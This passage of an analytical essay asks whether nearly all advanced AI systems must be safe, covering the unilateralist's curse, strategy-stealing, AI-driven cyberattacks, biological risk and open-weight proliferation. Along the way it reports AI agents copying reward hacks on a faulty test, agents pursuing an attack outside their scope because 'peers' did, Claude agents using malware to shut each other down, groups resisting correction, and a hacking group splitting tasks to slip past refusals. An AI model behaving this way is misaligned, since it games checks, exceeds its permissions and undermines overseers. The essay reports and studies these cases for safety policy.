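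Or the developers could vote on whether to release the system. If release required a majority and the ten made independent mistakes, they would wrongly release it only about three times in a million. This kind of restraint has some precedent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and they kept to it until a conference in February 1975 settled on guidelines. But a vote helps only if the losers accept the result, and a company that has spent billions on a model has a strong reason to release it anyway.

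The 40 per cent figure also assumes that the ten developers make unrelated mistakes. If they all use the same tests, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance of a release falls to 5 per cent, but voting no longer helps. However, developers aren't motivated only by the common good, and competition could easily push each one's chance of a convenient mistake above 5 per cent.

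*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues raise this point themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

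The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything scientists or journalists do. But mavericks have been good for the world partly because the world survived the ones who were wrong, so the objection has much less force for a release that might be catastrophic and irreversible.

### Does halving the number of unsafe systems halve the risk?

An argument about people in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) suggests that policies that fall short of near-universal safety might not reduce risk in proportion to the number of systems they make safe. For example, a law that made half of the unsafe systems safe might remove less than half of the risk.

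Bostrom imagines a technology that makes it easy for ordinary individuals to cause mass destruction. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use it even if they suffered greatly for it. Halving their number might reduce the risk to civilisation by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know how many it would take to destroy civilisation. One person might be enough if the technology is a virus that kills billions, but it might take hundreds if it is a bomb that destroys one city.

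An example shows why these numbers are so small. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and the number needed for disaster is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the group to 500 prevents disaster only if the number needed is more than 500. On a logarithmic scale, the numbers from 500 to 1,000 take up about 30 per cent of the last band, and so about 10 per cent of the whole range. With a million such people, there are six bands instead of three, and halving the group removes only 5 per cent of the risk.

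This passage is not about AI systems, and the simple model of independent systems gives a very different answer. In that model, if something stops 99 per cent of unsafe systems, halving *p* from 0.002 to 0.001 cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The answers differ because the model treats each unsafe system as a separate risk, whereas in Bostrom's argument the main uncertainty is about the technology itself and is the same for everyone who might use it.

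The simple model seems more accurate for a handful of frontier developers. If two of them are about to build unsafe systems, a regulator who stops one could reduce the danger a lot, and stopping both would reduce it further. Bostrom makes a similar exception for technologies that only a few people can use at first, such as the staff of a certain kind of laboratory, where better screening could noticeably reduce the danger. His argument fits open-weight models better. If 1,000 people have a model that will help them with mass murder, taking it away from 500 of them probably leaves most of the danger.

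AI also differs from people in ways that could make the risk harder or easier to reduce. One person can run many copies of a model, so halving the number of owners may not halve the number of systems. But a developer can make thousands of derived models safer by fixing the base model before release, whereas nobody can change the motives of a million people at once. Reducing the number of dangerous actors from a million to a thousand, which would halve the risk under Bostrom's assumptions, is probably impossible with people but may be possible with software.

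### Unsafe conduct can spread

All these calculations treat the unsafe share as fixed before the systems interact, but there is now experimental evidence that it may change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents learn to cheat from other agents. *Reward hacking* means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total, each a single session of a model.

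Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

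When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work and told them that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

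Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. They may have learned from the record that cheating was possible, even when the reviewer had rejected it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating by the end was only 12 per cent.

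A 99.9 per cent safety rate measured on isolated systems might not hold once those systems work together. In the model's terms, *p* can depend on what neighbouring systems do. Testing each system alone would then give regulators far too low an estimate of *p*.

These numbers are only a rough guide. About four-fifths of the agents used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also faded quickly in some settings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which suggests that developers can train models to resist this kind of influence. Most importantly, gaming a faulty test is very different from trying to kill people,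 and the study does not show that a willingness to kill would spread in the same way.

But something similar has happened outside the laboratory. During the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on an improvised message board. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes one agent, which noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the task was impossible and "peers doing it", and concluded that it should continue. Anderson cautions that the strength of this effect is unclear, because the agents who found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

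### If nearly all systems were safe

Near-universal safety might be necessary but not enough. A world full of apparently safe systems could go badly wrong in at least three ways, and how serious these are depends a lot on what "safe" means.

The simplest problem is that an obedient system will help a user who wants to do harm. Suppose that all 1,000 systems do exactly what their users want, but one user in 1,000 wants to cause a catastrophe. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that *p* is now the share of harmful users, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe without interception is again 37 per cent. A user might also be a government or company that wants to seize power, and there may be nobody with enough authority over it to intervene.

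Developers can train systems to refuse harmful requests, but users can hide what they are doing. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each copy could have behaved reasonably given the information it had.

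The main objection is that everyone else would have obedient AI too. Very few people want a catastrophe, and the rest could use their systems to detect attacks and fix weaknesses. This objection is strong where defence is about as easy as attack, as it may be for some kinds of software, but much weaker where one successful attack does most of the damage before anyone can respond.

Systems that are safe individually can also fail when they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination (agents with compatible aims fail to work together), conflict, and collusion (agents cooperate when people don't want them to). Sotala and Yampolskiy mention an early case, the "flash crash" of 2010. Automated trading contributed to a plunge in American share prices within minutes, although nobody had designed a program to crash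 the market.

Some experiments with newer systems are more worrying. Anderson reports that Anthropic put several Claude agents in one codebase and gave them conflicting goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The tasks were harmless, but the agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware. Anderson also cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that a group of agents can resist correction even when each member would accept it.

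Agents like these seem never to have been safe, since a safe agent would not write malware to win an argument about programming languages. The experiment may therefore only show that developers need to test agents in groups. The flash crash is harder to explain this way, because each program may have done roughly what its owner wanted. Still, the market recovered most of its losses the same day. A failure of this kind would be catastrophic only if it spread faster than people could halt it and did damage they could not reverse. Groups are also not always more dangerous than individuals. In another Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, swarms of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents that did the same amount of processing.

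The third problem could arise without an accident or an attacker. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI obeyed. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, and companies have needed workers and customers. This has given ordinary people some influence, even over institutions whose leaders cared little about them. If AI does most of the work, those institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

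Each step could look sensible. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because the results are better. After a few decades, people might still own shares and vote, but understand little about the decisions that shape their lives and have little ability to change them. Sotala and Yampolskiy anticipated part of this when they wrote that AGIs would become harder to replace as people came to rely on them, even if the AGIs stopped being subservient.

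Critics can object that this outcome is hard to reconcile with AI that does what people want. If people had trustworthy AI advisers, they could ask whether they were losing control and what to do about it. They would initially have the legal power to tax companies and restrict automation, and plenty of time to use it. The objection is persuasive if people would lose control because they didn't understand what was happening, but less so if they would lose it because of competition. A country could understand exactly what was happening and still expect to fall behind if it kept humans in charge while its rivals did not. Safe AI could help countries negotiate an agreement, but only if their governments wanted one.

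## Could safe AI systems keep unsafe ones in check?

If safe AI systems could reliably stop unsafe ones, the world could tolerate many unsafe systems, and the claim that nearly all must be safe would be too strict. This is probably the best argument against that claim. Very few people want a catastrophe, so most of the world's computing power, money and legal authority should end up supporting safe systems. Those systems could detect attacks, repair weaknesses, and compete with unsafe ones for customers and resources. Human societies survive despite some murderers and fraudsters, partly because everyone else outnumbers them.

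Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told *TIME* in 2024 that smarter, good AIs would take down those used by bad people, much as police and armies deal with human threats. This is plausible as long as the best-funded developers are also the careful ones. But police often arrive after the crime, and a delay that is tolerable for a burglary would not be for an engineered pandemic.

Robin Hanson relies on law more than on good AIs. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a blog post that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, he compares living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. AIs that own things would have a reason to defend property law against any AI that broke it, even if none of them cared about people. However, the AIs could agree to apply the law only among themselves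 and exclude humans. Human retirees have some protection against such exclusion because young workers expect to grow old.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more cautious proposal in *AI for AI Safety* (2025), that developers use AI for alignment research, for measuring risk, and for finding ways to restrain dangerous development. There may be a "sweet spot" when AI is good enough to speed up this work enormously but cannot yet overpower humanity. Good AIs would then not have to defeat bad ones, as long as they did enough useful work before anyone built an AI that could win such a fight.

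Carlsmith also writes that this could fail if tests don't reveal whether the work is any good, if misaligned AIs sabotage it, or if too little time passes between AI becoming able to help and becoming able to overpower us. AI already does a substantial share of Anthropic's research work, so it can help a lot, but nobody knows how much longer it will be too weak to overpower us.

### Copying the other side's strategy

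In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a more precise argument, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, for why a safe majority might be enough. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans can be divided into 99 groups with equal resources. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, there are 100 equally strong competitors, and by symmetry each can expect 1 per cent of the influence over the future. The humans can therefore expect 99 per cent between them.

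The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" means copying. For example, if the unaligned AI gets rich by designing better batteries, an aligned AI can design batteries too and give the profits to its owners.

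The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any first move and then follow that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't rule out catastrophe. "99 per cent in expectation" could mean that the unaligned AI certainly ends up with 1 per cent of the influence, which people could live with, or that it has a 1 per cent chance of taking everything.

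Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not know how to align AI. Unaligned AI could then think in ways that humans couldn't copy, because any AI they built to do that thinking might turn against them.

Humans are also fragile. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill people or release something that makes the planet uninhabitable. Humans can't copy this strategy, because an AI with backups and its own power supply doesn't need food or clean air. An AI that expects little from a peaceful future may also take gambles that would be terrible for everyone else. It has an advantage in bargaining too, because whoever cares more about avoiding a disaster is easier to threaten.

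Several other items on the list are about human values and attention. An AI could persuade people to want what it wants. Human values may drift from one generation to the next, while an AI could keep its goals fixed. People also spend much of their wealth on the present, whereas an AI that cares only about the distant future could reinvest everything. Christiano expected this last difference to give unaligned AI only a one-time advantage.

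Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, was less optimistic in the discussion below *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Dai argued that a one-time advantage could still deprive humanity of much of the future's value. Keeping an AI obedient may also conflict with keeping it competitive. An obedient AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than an unaligned AI that plans brilliantly for its own ends, and some of the unaligned AI's strategies may be too subtle for a human to understand and approve.

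Christiano replied that a good assistant would not take its instructions so narrowly. The user could ask it to make money and to make sure the user stays in control of the company and its profits, without naming a business. This is a fair answer if the AI knows what staying in control involves, but getting an AI to know that is part of the alignment problem. Christiano added another possible failure, which is that people might simply hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

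The items about values matter a lot for who shapes the next thousand years, but they are mostly too slow to cause a sudden catastrophe. Fragility and recklessness are the main reasons a safe majority might not be enough. The 99 groups can match an opponent who wants to get richer than they are, but that doesn't protect them from one willing to destroy things.

### The offence-defence balance

How much damage an outnumbered attacker can do depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance). Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this balance can shift simply because both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, the added investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. In a ground invasion, when both armies are small, the defender can't guard the whole border,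 so the attacker can go around the defending troops. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border, sending more attackers achieves much less.

A simplified example shows how this could work for software. Suppose that a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

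1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When an attacker and a defender are both bad at finding software flaws, the attacker usually finds none. When both are excellent, the defender has already repaired nearly all of them. At skill levels in between, the attacker nearly always gets in. So giving everyone better AI could make software much less secure for some years before making it more secure.

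The example leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding and the time repairs take to reach users. The two sides also may not search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the result will depend on who looks first. That could help defenders, since the best closed models are some months ahead of the models anyone can download.

### Cyberattacks

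Some of the best evidence on how well AI can now carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

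Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator account for the company's research systems. AISI planted no way in and told the models only the goal. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

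Attempts on 10,000 similar networks, at $168 each, would cost about $1.7 million. Many criminal groups and every government could afford that, so controlling most of the world's resources doesn't by itself protect the defenders. But a network's owner can also spend $168 to have an AI attack it first, then fix the weaknesses the AI finds. This is an example of strategy-stealing, and the owner has an advantage because it can give its AI the passwords and source code.

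Several test conditions helped the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to an intrusion. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it didn't work well with the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they did in this test, and better tools or a human guide might improve their results.

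The most important limitation is that no AI was defending the network, so AISI showed only that capable AI can beat a fixed set of defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides some evidence on whether an AI defender could catch an AI attacker. The model's average success rate was 100 per cent on network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent. On evading detection, it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the older model. If AI keeps getting better at breaking in but not at hiding, a defending AI would have a good chance of catching it. However, this comparison covers only two models, and the next one may be better at hiding.

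Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that AISI's test does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports. But Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Haigh also expects comparable open-weight models during 2027, because they are four to six months behind. This gives defenders a short head start, but to benefit from it they must install patches within hours instead of days, as Haigh advises, and replace old systems that can't be patched. Many organisations will be too slow to do this, however good their AI is.

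Defenders could escape this race for some software by proving that it has no flaws of a certain kind. In *formal verification*, someone states mathematically what a program must never do, then proves that it never does it. Ordinary testing is weaker because nobody can try every input. The proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude models proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that many programs use).

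Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under specified conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software"). A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so people didn't have to read all of their roughly 180 million lines or trust Claude. Claude also found and fixed bugs that years of testing had missed, including one that appeared only when an image file was almost 64 megabytes.

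A valid proof holds against any attacker, however intelligent, as long as its assumptions are true. This makes it a much better defence against superintelligence than a patch. But the proofs cover only certain failures, and only in simple programs for RISC-V processors, which few ordinary computers use. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody also has to specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong. For example, experts misconfigured AISI's own router, and no proof about a software library would have caught the mistake.

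On balance, attackers seem to have the advantage in software now, but defenders could gain it later. Claude found bugs that years of testing had missed, so defenders evidently still had many left to find. How much harm attackers do in the meantime depends mostly on how quickly ordinary organisations can change.

### Biological weapons

Strategy-stealing doesn't work nearly as well in biology, because designing a second virus doesn't protect anyone from the first. Defenders have to notice an outbreak, develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture billions of doses and get people to take them. AI can speed up vaccine design, but that step is already fast. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December.

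Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning is also less reassuring about pathogens. Defenders might find nearly all the flaws in a program, but there are far too many possible pathogens to prepare for each one, and nobody can immunize eight billion people in a few hours. Cleaner indoor air and other protections that work against many pathogens could change this, but they don't depend on safe AI systems policing unsafe ones.

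Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't show that the models would have given such help, and a novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The physical work also gives safe AI systems a chance to intervene, for instance by flagging a suspicious DNA order or noticing that somebody is buying equipment that makes no sense for their business.

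However, safe systems have nothing to detect when a person runs an open-weight model on their own hardware until the physical work begins, and someone with a legitimate laboratory may never look suspicious. Missing one case could be enough to allow a pandemic. Biology therefore supports the claim that nearly all advanced AI systems must be safe much more strongly than hacking does, at least for models whose help could turn an attempt that would have failed into one that succeeds.

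### Persuasion

Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written content can already influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. Safe AI could defend people by checking claims and warning them about manipulation. It would also be arguing for what is true, which helps when people can check the facts themselves.

A safe AI can't copy every persuasive strategy an unsafe one uses. If "safe" includes being honest, it can't answer a frightening lie with a comforting one. It also can't counter an unsafe AI's influence unless people consult it and believe it. Someone who enjoys being flattered by one AI may not ask another whether the flattery is sincere.

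Persuading a whole population usually takes time, so others can argue back, and voters can change their minds later. Persuasion is more dangerous when the attacker needs only one person, such as an administrator who can open a network or a technician who can make a virus. Even many honest advisers won't help if the technician never tells them about the conversation. The offence-defence balance is probably less clear for persuasion than for hacking or biology, because few people know how easily something much cleverer than they are could persuade them.

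### When a safe majority would be enough

These arguments assume that the safe majority really is safe. As Sotala and Yampolskiy replied to Hanson, somebody has to build safe AGIs before AGIs can help enforce the law. So if humans need AIs to do the enforcing, LeCun's and Hanson's arguments don't remove the need to solve alignment. At most, they reduce the number of developers who have to use the solution. People also have to be able to tell which systems are safe, which is becoming harder because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models more often detect when they are being tested. A dangerous system could therefore pass its tests and be used to enforce the law.

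Enforcement by AI also needs a slow transition, because safe systems can't restrain one that suddenly gets far ahead. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe several ways this could happen, including a breakthrough that lets AGIs run on far less hardware. Suppose an unsafe developer has 1 per cent of the world's AI chips and secretly discovers how to run equally good AIs on a hundredth of the usual hardware. It could then run slightly more AIs than everybody else combined, so safe systems would do less than half of the AI labour even if they ran on all the other chips.

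The majority also has to devote enough resources to defence. If unsafe systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and use all of it to attack, while the others use 1 per cent of theirs to defend, the two sides are using almost the same amount. The defenders must also spread their effort over everything worth attacking. A single AI guardian with authority over all the others could coordinate them better, but then everyone's safety would depend on the guardian. Defending AIs also need permission to act. For example, an AI that detects an intrusion at night can do little if it has to wait until morning for a manager to approve disconnecting the server.

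Finally, defenders must be able to respond before the damage becomes catastrophic. They may be able to do this for most hacking, since organisations can isolate computers and restore backups, though an attack on power grids or weapons would be much harder to recover from. They probably can't do it yet for a well-designed pandemic. The same majority of safe AIs could therefore be enough for one capability and not for another. A government might reasonably let people use AIs that are excellent at finding software flaws, once defenders have had time to use them, and still try to keep every AI that can design a pandemic virus away from people who would misuse it.

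## If dangerous capability spreads anyway, can society withstand it?

A government can keep a dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it only until those people can get an equally capable one somewhere else. If that takes decades, restricting access may be enough. If it takes months, society will have to live with those people having the capability, and the harm they do will depend a lot on how well society has prepared.

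### How fast capability spreads

The release of open-weight models is the easiest route to measure. Raschka's estimate that the best of them is three months behind closed models uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

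In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months, based on an index of cybersecurity tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on this index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The best closed models had reached 171.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model from the previous November.

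These estimates differ partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after both cybersecurity comparisons, and partly because the tests measure different skills. Results can differ even between cybersecurity tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding known flaws. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores in Epoch AI's index come from only a few tests.

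Open models may also do better on tests than in real work. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed the gap was about six months, because he thought the model's practical performance probably fell short of its scores. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

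These figures exclude unreleased closed models, so the true lead is probably longer. But criminals don't need the best model if last year's is good enough.

The lag is also longer for people without a data centre. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. So a well-funded group might wait three to seven months for a capability, and someone at home might wait about a year.

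A capability can also spread because training gets cheaper as developers find more efficient methods. If the cost of reaching a given capability fell to a third every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, and a rule that covered only training runs above a fixed amount of compute would miss it. This doesn't depend on the leading companies, so they can't prevent it by keeping their models private.

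In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, so it needs access to that model. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude explains part of Kimi K3's progress, though nowhere near all of it. A company can make distillation harder by restricting who uses its model, but it then loses customers.

Stealing a closed model's weights would close the whole gap at once. Kimi K3's weights would fit on one ordinary hard drive, and so would those of a closed model of similar size. A spy agency would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so the theft might add only one more owner, but a thief who published the weights would make them available to everyone.

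### Nonproliferation or resilience

*Nonproliferation* policy is meant to keep dangerous capability out of most hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't work for long with AI and that governments should mainly invest in resilience. They proposed this in *AI as Normal Technology* and developed it in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. Advanced chips look like the nearest equivalent, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model benefits from training done on someone else's chips.

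Nonproliferation also relies on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, every organisation that had relied on the restriction would be vulnerable at once, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. Resilience spreads defences across society, so a single failure does less harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that strict nonproliferation would require governments to take more and more power over what people may build and publish.

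For cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government agencies that can't defend themselves well. They would also extend bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) beyond technology companies' products. For biology, they propose screening DNA orders better, using AI to judge which new compounds are riskiest, and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts would also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences. Nearly all of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

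They support the argument with the history of computer security. Worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, caused billions of dollars in damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, and getting better at patching it, and governments didn't restrict access to computers.

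A more recent example is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds enormous numbers of odd inputs to other software to see what breaks it. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone can download one. Fuzzers mostly helped defenders, who could run them with full access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that attackers briefly had a great advantage.

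The analogy with fuzzers is weaker than it looks. A fuzzer finds an input that makes a program crash, but turning the crash into a working attack used to take an expert. AI can now do that too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Patching is one of the main successes in Narayanan and Kapoor's history, but a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, so it protects people only if they get the update before an AI works out how to exploit the flaw.

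### The test of October 2026

Several serious security incidents in one week of October 2026, which people in the industry called "Black October", provide some evidence of how well society copes. Vaishnavi Sundararajan's *Black October* describes the most alarming one, in which two security groups used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work.

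The defence went badly at first. Details of the attack leaked before a fix was ready, volunteers did much of the repair work, and the fix didn't cover older versions of PHP. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

But the damage was much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, found widespread attempts but far fewer confirmed break-ins. In the largest campaign it describes, attackers took control of 24 firewalls in four countries, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. An attacker has to adapt the method to each target. Hacktron found that leading closed models could do this within hours, but the open models it tested couldn't.

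This is good news for resilience, but open models' lag behind closed ones may have helped protect people. If the open models had been as good, many more of those millions of attempts might have succeeded.

A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had made a bolder claim about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in April. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if the model's weights had leaked. GLM-5.3 had since become about as capable, by his estimate, and little had changed in the month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after Black October, he largely stood by this claim but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

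Lambert seems right that no disaster has happened so far. But a few weeks is a short time, and the most skilful intruders may not have been noticed yet. The evidence also covers only hacking, where defenders can repair a flaw after somebody has used it.

### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, admires *AI as Normal Technology* and agrees that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far. But he asks what happens if the essay is wrong. Unlike cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into something more dangerous, AI might learn to build better AI. Dangerous capabilities could then appear faster than laws and economies can adjust.

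According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson is especially worried that AI develops abilities its makers didn't expect, and therefore thinks the government may have to take extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Unexpected AI abilities make resilience harder, because nobody can build a specific defence against an attack they haven't imagined. They also make it harder to ban specific capabilities, because regulators would have to name those capabilities in advance. They are less of a problem for general measures, such as delaying every very powerful model or keeping backups of everything important.

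Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Thompson doesn't spell out the restrictions. They reasonably ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models or limit where researchers can travel. But resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to work together for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this. That is a large concession, because restricting a few companies is much easier to organise.

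So Thompson's side can say that resilience is better only in theory. If a government won't pay to protect hospitals from hackers who are already attacking them, it may not pay for defences against an engineered pandemic that nobody has seen. Still, a restriction that delays the threat by six months does little good if the same government wastes that time.

### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, took a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Reaching a new capability for the first time is expensive, but the cost then falls quickly, so keeping it from most people permanently would take increasingly intrusive control. Toner therefore proposed that society use the time between the first sign that a capability is coming and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare.

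This position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it may sound. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limiting access might help in the short run. They object to governments treating the delay as the whole defence.

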